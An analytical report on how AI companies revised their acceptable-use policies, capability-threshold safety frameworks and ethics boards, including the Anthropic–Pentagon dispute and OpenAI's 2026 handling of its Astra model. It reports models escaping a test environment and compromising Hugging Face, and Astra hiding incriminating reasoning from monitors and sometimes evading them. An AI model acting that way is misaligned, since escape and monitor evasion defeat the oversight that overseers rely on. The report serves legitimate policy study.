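### Promises at Google and Anthropic

Google made a similar change more openly. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, the company published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. The revised principles call for human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, which leaves Google to judge each project. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained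 the revision partly by citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead.

Google's weapons pledge restricted the company's own projects and was never an acceptable-use policy for customers. But it was about as close to a bright-line rule as a company's ethical principles get, and it lasted less than seven years. Google dropped it to be free to do work that the pledge ruled out, or at least to decide about that work case by case, not because the word "weapons" had become unclear.

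Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its policy. In August 2025 it announced new prohibitions on using its models to attack computers and networks, citing the growing abilities of AI agents. Two other changes have little to do with what newer models can do. Anthropic narrowed a broad ban on political content to cover mainly deception, disruption of elections and the targeting of voters. It also limited its extra requirements for high-risk uses, such as legal or financial advice, to products that consumers use directly.

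Public policies also don't bind every customer equally. Klyman's 2024 survey of 30 developers, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, pointed out that a company in a restricted industry might negotiate a more permissive private contract, while regulators and the public might assume that the published policy applied. Enforcement was hard to see too. Stanford researchers examined ten leading developers in 2023 and found that only three disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they did so. Those figures are old, but private terms have since become a much more important problem.

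### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, is the best available test of whether a company will keep a written limit when a powerful customer wants it removed. Most of what outsiders know about the negotiations comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

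American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. By January 2026 this policy permitted uses including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not enforce either ban technically and could not see how the defence department used the models, so the limits existed only in the contract. The department had not treated these limits as a danger. It had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

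That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address.

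The reliability argument for banning autonomous weapons gets weaker as models become more reliable, so Anthropic would eventually have to revise the ban or find another reason for it. The argument about surveillance, however, gets stronger as models improve, at least until legislators act.

Anthropic's willingness to make exceptions seems to have made matters worse. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had discussed exceptions at a meeting in December 2025. By his account, the department would have had to call the company in real time to ask for one. He had earlier described this as Anthropic claiming "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy, but the department's alarm is understandable.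 For most customers, the chance of an exception makes a strict rule easier to accept. A commander in the middle of an operation might prefer a flat ban to having to phone a supplier, because the answer would be known beforehand.

Mistrust also grew because an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic put into the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

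On 24 February the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats seem inconsistent, since one treats Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic was formally designated a supply chain risk on 3 March. Around the time of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

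Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. It won the first case on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public and had failed to give the company a proper chance to respond first. Lin noted that the day after Hegseth finalised the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible new contract, writing "I think we are very close here". The ruling left the department free to buy its AI elsewhere.

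In the second case, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled the other way on 25 September, upholding a separate designation by two votes to one. It applied a broader 2018 law, which the majority read as covering any person who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic had shown that it could not alter or switch off a model once the department had it. The majority answered that the department would need new versions, each of which Anthropic shapes through training. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court also mentioned occasions when restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. In one such case, which Lin examined, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic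 worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The pace of AI development mattered a good deal to this reasoning. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas observed that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). A customer who accepts two written limits on today's model can't be sure how its successor will behave. Since the department expected to keep upgrading, it would in practice be relying on Anthropic's future judgment as well as the written terms.

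Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at subversive and deceptive acts and did not cover a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and being called a threat to national security. If she is right, the ruling weakens every AI company's written limits on military use.

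The government's side also has a serious argument. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the department, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But it objects to a supplier becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's usage policy. This is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to punish Anthropic. The argument also assumes that the law already forbids the worst uses, which Amodei doubted in the case of surveillance.

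On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. For now, only one of the two designations stands.

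Anthropic kept its two bans, knowing that this could be expensive. By its own undisputed estimate, the measures challenged in California would have cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they had come back into force. But the company had already conceded most of its other bans. The remaining two also bound only Anthropic, so the department could take its surveillance or weapons work to another supplier. Outsiders cannot tell whether the department ever wanted to use Claude for either purpose.

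It is also hard to know how much it mattered that the limits were written down, because Amodei could have refused the same uses without any policy. Having them in writing probably helped Anthropic answer the charge that it was meddling in operations. The bans had been in the military usage policy from the beginning, so the company could plausibly say that it had never tried to restrict the department "in an ad hoc manner". An executive who turned down individual missions would have had a much weaker answer.

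OpenAI's November 2026 policy requires national security customers to preserve human judgment over the use of force and to respect its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance. But Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon AI contract include the "any lawful use" clause. OpenAI notes that express permissions in existing agreements still apply, so readers can't tell from the policy what the Pentagon may do. Klyman had described this gap between public policies and private contracts two years earlier.

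### How much the speed of AI explains

Judging by the wording of OpenAI's 14 entries, new AI abilities explain very little of the change in its policies. The policy texts and events outside the company change that conclusion somewhat.

| Cause | Entries, by their wording | What the texts and other companies add |
|---|---|---|
| New capability | 1, on code generation (August 2021) | OpenAI's move from "decisions" to "actions"; Anthropic's 2025 rules on attacks by agents |
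| New law | 1, on prohibitions under applicable laws (January 2025) | Possibly the rules on professional advice |
| Vetting of customers | 4, including the end of approval and of registration | Rapid growth in the number of users |
| Commercial or political pressure | None | OpenAI's military ban, Google's pledge, Anthropic's concessions to the Pentagon |
| Tidying | 7, such as merging or simplifying documents | The January 2024 "clarity" entry, which also loosened a rule |
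| Several at once | 1 (October 2026) | Agents, national security work and the protection of OpenAI's models from imitators |

Some of these assignments are debatable. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, notes that OpenAI's October 2025 rule on professional advice was in line with new state laws, including a Californian one on AI-generated messages to patients. But Klyman found in 2024 that 8 of 30 developers already restricted legal, medical and financial advice, so the laws can't be the whole explanation. Bans on using a model's outputs to train other models are also old. Anthropic and several smaller developers had them by 2024, and OpenAI describes its 2026 text as clarifying existing restrictions.

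Companies with similar models have different acceptable-use rules, which suggests that technology is not the main influence on them. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of five providers, collected in November 2025, against 15 categories of restriction. Anthropic covered all 15, OpenAI 13, Google 10, DeepSeek 8 and xAI 7. Only four categories appeared in all five sets of terms: illegal activity, violence and hatred, child safety, and abuse of the platform. The method favours Anthropic and OpenAI, because the categories come from those two companies' own documents. It also records only whether a topic appears, which is little guide to how strict the rule is or whether anyone enforces it. Even so, differences between the models can't easily explain a gap of 15 to 7.

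The same study found that companies were launching products faster than they updated their terms. OpenAI's service terms stated that its services were not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. In January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health and reported that over 230 million people a week were asking health and wellness questions. A user could reasonably wonder whether to go by the terms or the product, although the two don't strictly contradict each other, since answering a question about diet isn't treatment. Anthropic launched a healthcare product the same month while classing healthcare as a high-risk use. This conflicted less with its terms, which allowed such uses as long as a human checked the results and the people affected knew about the AI.

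New products appear to play a larger role in changes to privacy policies. In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025), Tao and colleagues compared successive versions of 74 privacy policies from 11 providers, matched the edits to events in the industry, and identified product releases and regulatory action as the main drivers. A privacy policy has to describe what data a company collects, so a product that collects something new more or less forces an edit. A usage policy can stay the same when a new product comes out, even if the old wording no longer fits well, so its changelog will tend to understate how much the technology has changed.

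The speed of AI progress therefore directly explains only a small part of the rewriting, mainly the rules on code and on agents. Its indirect effect is probably larger, because better models attract more users and more powerful customers. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" in the same meeting where he threatened Anthropic. The Pentagon would have had little reason to argue over two sentences in Anthropic's usage policy if the model had been mediocre.

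## Whether capability thresholds held when models reached them

Capability thresholds tie a company's duties to what its models can do, so faster AI progress should affect these thresholds more directly than it affects acceptable-use policies. Anthropic and OpenAI have the longest records with capability thresholds. Both published safety frameworks in 2023 and have since built models that reached, or might have reached, a threshold that required burdensome measures.

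### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with its own safeguards. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place before a model reached that level. It later published eight more versions of the policy.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
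|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safety levels, the commitment to pause, and tests every three months |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests every six months, and a wider exception for when competitors are less careful |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | A new threshold for helping state weapons programmes, and two thresholds for automated AI research where there had been one |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Fewer kinds of insider that ASL-3 security has to stop |
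| 3.0 | February 2026 | No commitment to pause, a single threshold for automated research, and regular risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | A clearer definition of automated research |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | A larger role for the company's trust in external reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | A revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Another change to the definition of automated research |

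Anthropic's commitment to pause always had an exception, which widened over time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI that gives only their own views, traces the changes. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. From October 2024 it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which is far more likely than a global emergency when several companies are racing.

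Anthropic also reviewed its own compliance in October 2024 and found four lapses. It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the tasks the policy named for testing autonomy, although the policy arguably required an amendment first. Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests were not set up to establish the policy's safety margin for sixfold growth in scale. Anthropic said its methods couldn't predict abilities that precisely.

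Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and a three-day delay surely did little harm. But it then doubled the interval between tests to six months, on the grounds that rushing makes tests worse. It could have kept the three-month interval and added a short grace period. The problems with the named tasks and the sixfold margin arose because the policy was out of date or required something nobody knew how to do, whereas with the late tests Anthropic changed the rule to fit its own performance.

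The first threshold with demanding requirements came into play in May 2025. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give meaningful help with weapons of mass destruction, so it launched the model with ASL-3 protections, which include filters on what the model will answer and tighter security against theft. It has kept those protections since. Eight days before the launch, however, Anthropic eased the security requirement in version 2.2 of its policy. The earlier version required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version exempted all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised.

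### A threshold that was hard to rule out

The next threshold for automated research was a model able to "fully automate" the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, it conceded that the assessment had become uncomfortably subjective. It therefore published a sabotage risk report for the model, as it had promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to do for every later model that was clearly more capable. This was a sensible way to handle an unclear threshold, because the company did much of the work that crossing it would have required without having to settle whether the model had crossed it.

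Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold in version 3.0. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one, which had been Anthropic's measure for the higher of the two old thresholds. Anthropic no longer commits to writing an affirmative case at any level of automated research, although its risk reports may include some of the same material.

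Readers then pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean that a model doubles what each researcher gets done or that it doubles how quickly AI itself improves. Version 3.1 chose the second meaning. That is probably harder to reach, because research also depends on computing power, which a better assistant doesn't supply. Anthropic described this as a clarification that left the substance much the same, and its earlier wording supports that. But Anthropic had struggled to rule out the lower threshold in February, and by April it had only the higher one to consider.

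### The end of the commitment to pause

Version 3.0 also separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections as its own commitments, moved security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model to the industry recommendations, and dropped the commitment to pause.

Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first was that the overall danger depends on every leading developer, so if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. The second was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

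The second reason is a serious criticism of thresholds in general. Suppose testers think there is a 60% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and declaring that it has would delay the company by six months. Managers can resist the declaration without lying, by asking for another round of tests or questioning the 60%. Conclusive evidence would leave little room for this, but Anthropic had just said that its evidence was becoming more subjective, so the rule was most open to bias when its result had the greatest consequences.

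One remedy is to remove the burdensome consequence, and another is to let outsiders decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations exist to conduct broad external reviews. Williams and Freund respond that the company could help create them, for example by committing to work with them.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first and warmed to it after studying it. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The third option, which they think was best, was to drop the commitment openly and offer something in return. Anthropic offered the risk reports, which also cover some models it uses only internally, and a public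 "roadmap" of safety goals that it doesn't treat as binding. It also promised to try to match any competitor with better safeguards, if the cost was comparable.

They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, a release without adequate safeguards would have been a public scandal, and a pause would have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously. A risk report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without offering more transparency. And they describe Anthropic as grading its own homework, because it sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact.

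Other critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was firmer than it was. Williams and Freund have some sympathy with this complaint, but they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Their argument for honesty depends heavily on that doubt, but even a promise that a company will probably break can be useful if breaking it would embarrass the company.

Anthropic's default also changed. Under the old policy, it started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead. Both policies depend on competitors, but Anthropic would have had to announce and defend lowering its safeguards under the old policy, whereas now it can leave them as they are.

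Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic may still pause whenever it sees fit, which it could always do without a policy. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it couldn't meet its remaining commitments.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models from Low to Critical on four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would score each model without safeguards and then with them. It could release a model only if its score with safeguards was Medium or below, and develop it further only if that score was High or below.

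One of the document's invented examples is close to what happened in 2026. In it, staff forecast that a model in training will reach the Critical level in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training the model until safeguards can hold the risk at High. If the company can find a qualified outside auditor, the auditor confirms that the safeguards can do this before any work that would take the model to Critical goes ahead.

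In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz welcomed the framework but thought its Critical thresholds were too high. He warned that it would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit and didn't game the measurements.

OpenAI replaced its first Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It dropped the Low and Medium levels, which it said had played no part in its work. It also dropped persuasion, arguing that this risk needed broader social responses and didn't meet its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument unconvincing because he thought the need for action by society did not relieve OpenAI of responsibility.

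The most important change for Astra was that OpenAI stopped scoring the model a second time with its safeguards on. It rightly called that method flawed. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on a test of dangerous skills, even if a determined attacker could get it to comply. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately and judges whether together they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

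The ailabwatch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new text clearly better than the old one, but objected that it wasn't much of a commitment because it didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI made an exception that let it lower its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, show that its safeguards were still stronger than the competitor's, and conclude that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI didn't invoke this exception in its August and early September announcements about Astra.

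| | December 2023 text | April 2025 text | What OpenAI did with Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Critical level in cybersecurity** | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in all software, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target | The second condition is the same, but for the first, "many" well-defended critical systems are enough | It found that Astra met the 2025 definition |
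| **Further development** | Only if safeguards bring the score down to High | None until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a "Critical standard" | It paused work that didn't meet new security requirements and continued some of the rest |
| **Release** | Only if safeguards bring the score down to Medium | Only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | It judged that they did, and restricted the most advanced cybersecurity uses |

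The 2025 text was stricter in one respect, because a model could reach the Critical level without being able to attack all software. But its release condition was looser, or at least much vaguer.

OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it had not done so when Astra arrived.

### Astra, from 7 August to 3 September 2026

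On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent for risky actions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the framework required the slowdown and that this was possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability.

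OpenAI was already dealing with an accident in which other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment in July and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The framework had largely failed to cover this risk. Below the Critical level, it required cybersecurity safeguards against a model acting on its own during large-scale use inside the company, but it had no equivalent requirement for test runs.

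OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. If an alarm suggested a serious security violation and staff couldn't show within 30 minutes that it was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

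OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra its first Critical model and announced that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

OpenAI also promised on 18 August to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards in training as well as deployment. Constantin (2026) described this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and wrote that it was working on a framework to codify them. In November it published an account of its safeguards from research to release, *Managing frontier AI risk*. No third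 version of the framework seems to have appeared by early December, so OpenAI developed, designated and released its first Critical model under a text it had expected to replace before such a model existed.

A framework also needs people to apply it. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which ran the tests and wrote monthly reports under the 2023 framework. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed.

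### What the threshold did

The threshold gave OpenAI a reason to slow down before it was sure of the danger. Staff had a written description of the ability that mattered, and the company had decided long before that a model with that ability would need safeguards during development as well as at release. When the test results came back, staff didn't first have to argue about whether hacking ability justified a delay. OpenAI acted within a day, which is fast for any kind of governance, and did so publicly, so outsiders could follow what it did next.

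It is less clear how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. On 18 August OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities as reasons. On 1 September it said the two-week pause followed the incident and connected the pause with hardening its training systems. No threshold had triggered that response, and OpenAI might well have paused anyway if Astra had been weaker. The threshold more clearly led to the strictest security for work with Astra, monitoring of all the model's tool use, suspension of work that did not meet these requirements, and some delay to the release.

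The framework's strongest requirement had little visible effect. At the Critical level, OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It never fully halted work on Astra. It could argue that it didn't have to, because it did not formally designate the model Critical until 1 September, when the new safeguards were in place. The large training run had resumed four days earlier. This argument fits the wording of the halt requirement, but it means a company can avoid a halt by working on safeguards before it finishes its assessment. OpenAI did apply many of the restrictions during the assessment, as the framework's separate provision for models "forecasted to reach" Critical also required.

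### What people had to judge

The first judgment was whether Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's experts gave the model a widely used browser and an operating system to attack, without hints. After 29 hours, it broke into a version of the browser that lacked some of the normal protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports tests by Irregular, an outside security company, in which Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to argue that Astra was below the threshold, but it gave more weight to its own tests and chose the stricter answer.

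Another threshold in the same document shows how much depends on where the company sets its cut-off. Astra did not reach the High level for AI self-improvement, which describes a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career research engineer. One test used 41 real bugs that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra scored 78%, below OpenAI's cut-off. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that cut-off is in the right place. A misplaced cut-off would have mattered little this time, because the High level for self-improvement requires only better security.

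OpenAI also had to decide which security controls a Critical model required. Its 2025 framework describes the controls for High models over two pages but leaves those for Critical models for later. OpenAI worked them out in July and August, when it already had the model that needed them. This part of the framework was a standard in the legal sense, since OpenAI set its content only when a case arose.

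Finally, OpenAI had to judge whether the remaining risk was small enough. Some of its evidence was strong. In tests where users tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol without its usual safeguards tried to do so 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

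Other evidence cast doubt on whether the safeguards were sufficient. At a refusal rate of 91.5%, the model failed to refuse about one request in 12, although OpenAI has further safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Monitoring relies partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and Astra was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. This weakness mattered because OpenAI was relying on monitoring as a second line of defence in case the model misbehaved. Six days after release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that an absence of failures in its tests didn't prove the model reliable in other settings.

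Reasonable people could have released Astra on this evidence or waited. OpenAI published more than most companies do, and enough for outsiders to argue about the decision. But the framework doesn't specify what refusal rate or level of monitoring is sufficient, so nobody could use it to show that the decision was wrong. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with advice from the internal Safety Advisory Group. The company later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in alignment tests.

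The 2023 framework would have given outsiders a clearer test, since OpenAI would have needed a score of Medium or below with the safeguards on. But it might not have given a safer result, because that score was a poor guide to the danger. Astra refuses most dangerous requests, so it could have scored well on the method that OpenAI later rejected.

### Out of date or too easy to change

One explanation for the weaknesses in this record is that the documents went out of date, as the tests clearly did. When evaluating Astra, OpenAI retired both tests it had used for the High level in cybersecurity because they had become too easy. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, even at the lowest reasoning setting, though OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of the flaws in training. Anthropic's named tasks for autonomy lasted about a year.

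Descriptions of dangerous abilities have lasted longer. OpenAI wrote its definition of Critical cyber ability in 2023, loosened one condition in 2025, and could still use it to pick out a model in 2026. Anthropic's threshold, the ability to "fully automate" the work of an entry-level researcher, was less successful, perhaps because it is vaguer than breaking into a well-defended system. It is easier to show that a model has broken into a browser than to show that it could do everything a junior colleague does.

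The documents also had gaps. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that it needed to go beyond its framework and look more closely at what models do during training and testing. This kind of drift is more serious because a model can do harm where the rule doesn't apply.

Anthropic's commitment to pause if safeguards weren't ready, however, makes as much sense for a model from 2026 as for one from 2023, so its age does not explain why Anthropic dropped it. Anthropic did so because keeping the commitment had become too great a disadvantage while others carried on. Fast progress added to the disadvantage, since a three-month pause leaves a company further behind when its competitors are improving quickly. According to Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, some of the security Anthropic had expected to need also turned out to be more than anyone can currently achieve. But the commitment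 ended because Anthropic, which had written it, also had the power to end it. That power also let Anthropic lengthen the interval between tests, narrow its security standard and remove a research threshold soon after struggling to show that a model had not reached it.

OpenAI is a partial counterexample. It had the same power to change its text and had even announced a forthcoming update, yet it left the 2025 version in place and accepted delays under it. But it didn't need to change the text to release Astra, because in 2025 it had already replaced a fixed condition for release with one that called for judgment. Anthropic had made a firmer promise, and to be sure of never having to keep it, the company had to remove it publicly. A company with vaguer wording can relax its standards in practice without publishing a new version.

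Expense and delay probably matter as much as either explanation. Anthropic added its ASL-3 protections, and OpenAI accepted a few weeks of delay and large monitoring costs. Neither company has shown that it would stop for a year because of a threshold. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that, the day after OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic's position was that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for one. Axios also reported that neither company was stopping.

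Both companies now rely less on a single trigger. Anthropic publishes risk reports every few months, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any leading reinforcement learning run continues. These routine requirements avoid arguments over whether a model has crossed a threshold and reduce the incentive to deny that it has. However, whoever reads the report must still make the hardest decision, whether to stop.

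## What advisory ethics boards achieved

Technology companies set up ethics boards without binding power years before the first safety frameworks appeared. One collapsed in nine days, but some internal committees have lasted for years.

### Google's external council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The company's post, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), named eight outside members who would consider difficult questions that arose under Google's AI principles, such as those about facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The members included a behavioural economist, a philosopher, a former US deputy secretary of state and the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google planned to hold four meetings that year, starting in April, and to publish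 a summary of the discussions.

The post didn't give members a right to see internal documents or name an executive who would have to respond to their advice. Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux (2022), in *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog*, add that it was unclear which projects the council would monitor or to whom it would report, and that Google expected members to work unpaid. The agenda was also open, and Reuters (2019) quoted Kent Walker, the executive who announced the council, as wanting to "see what agenda they want to set".

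Google ended its AI ethics council on 4 April 2019, before it had held a formal meeting and after employees had objected to its membership. On 1 April, Fortune (2019) reported an open letter calling for the removal of one member, Heritage Foundation president Kay Coles James, over her views on transgender people, gay rights and immigration. Almost a thousand people had signed by then, including academics and others outside Google, according to MIT Technology Review (2019). The number of Google employees who signed later reached nearly 2,500. Another member, Dyan Gibbens, drew criticism because she ran a drone company.

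The council therefore never influenced a product. Its collapse is good evidence that a company should choose members carefully, but weak evidence about advisory boards in general, because the members never gave Google any advice. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, Sam Gregory, of the human rights group Witness, thought such a group needed the authority to reject projects, and Irina Raicu, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could affect products when AI was developing so fast. Raicu also criticised Google for not explaining how it had chosen the members. Without published criteria, Google had little basis for defending James's appointment or replacing her.

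### Axon's board

Axon, which makes Tasers, body cameras and police software, kept its board much longer. It launched the board in April 2018 to advise on its AI products, especially their effects on communities (Axon, 2018). The members specialized in fields such as AI, privacy, policing and civil liberties. One of them, Jeremy Gillula, said that year that the board would not be able to affect policy directly, according to MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data*.

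Axon nevertheless took some important advice from its ethics board. The board recommended against adding face recognition to body cameras, and in June 2019 the company promised to comply, as Biometric Update's *Axon increases AI Ethics Board diversity with three new members* reports. This was a concession because competitors could still sell the feature. Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work* describes a 2020 case in which Axon disconnected a tool for collecting evidence from social media after board members worried that it would invade people's privacy and pass deepfakes to the police.

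The members could also see products Axon was only considering. In spring 2022 the company asked them about a small trial of a drone carrying a Taser, which police would use only where they might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted 8 to 4 against the trial. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible trial would need. They had begun a public report.

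On 2 June 2022, soon after the mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones and live-streaming cameras in schools and other public places. The board had never reviewed this use. Its chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, told The Markup (2023) that he had "begged" the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without consulting the board, which the company's operating principles required. Smith said in his defence that the drone might save lives and that the public debate about school safety should include the idea (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022).

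Nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned on 6 June, and Axon halted the project. *Axon Ethics Board members resign* (Henriquez, 2022) reports that the board had 13 members. The Markup reports 12, which matches the number of votes on the trial.

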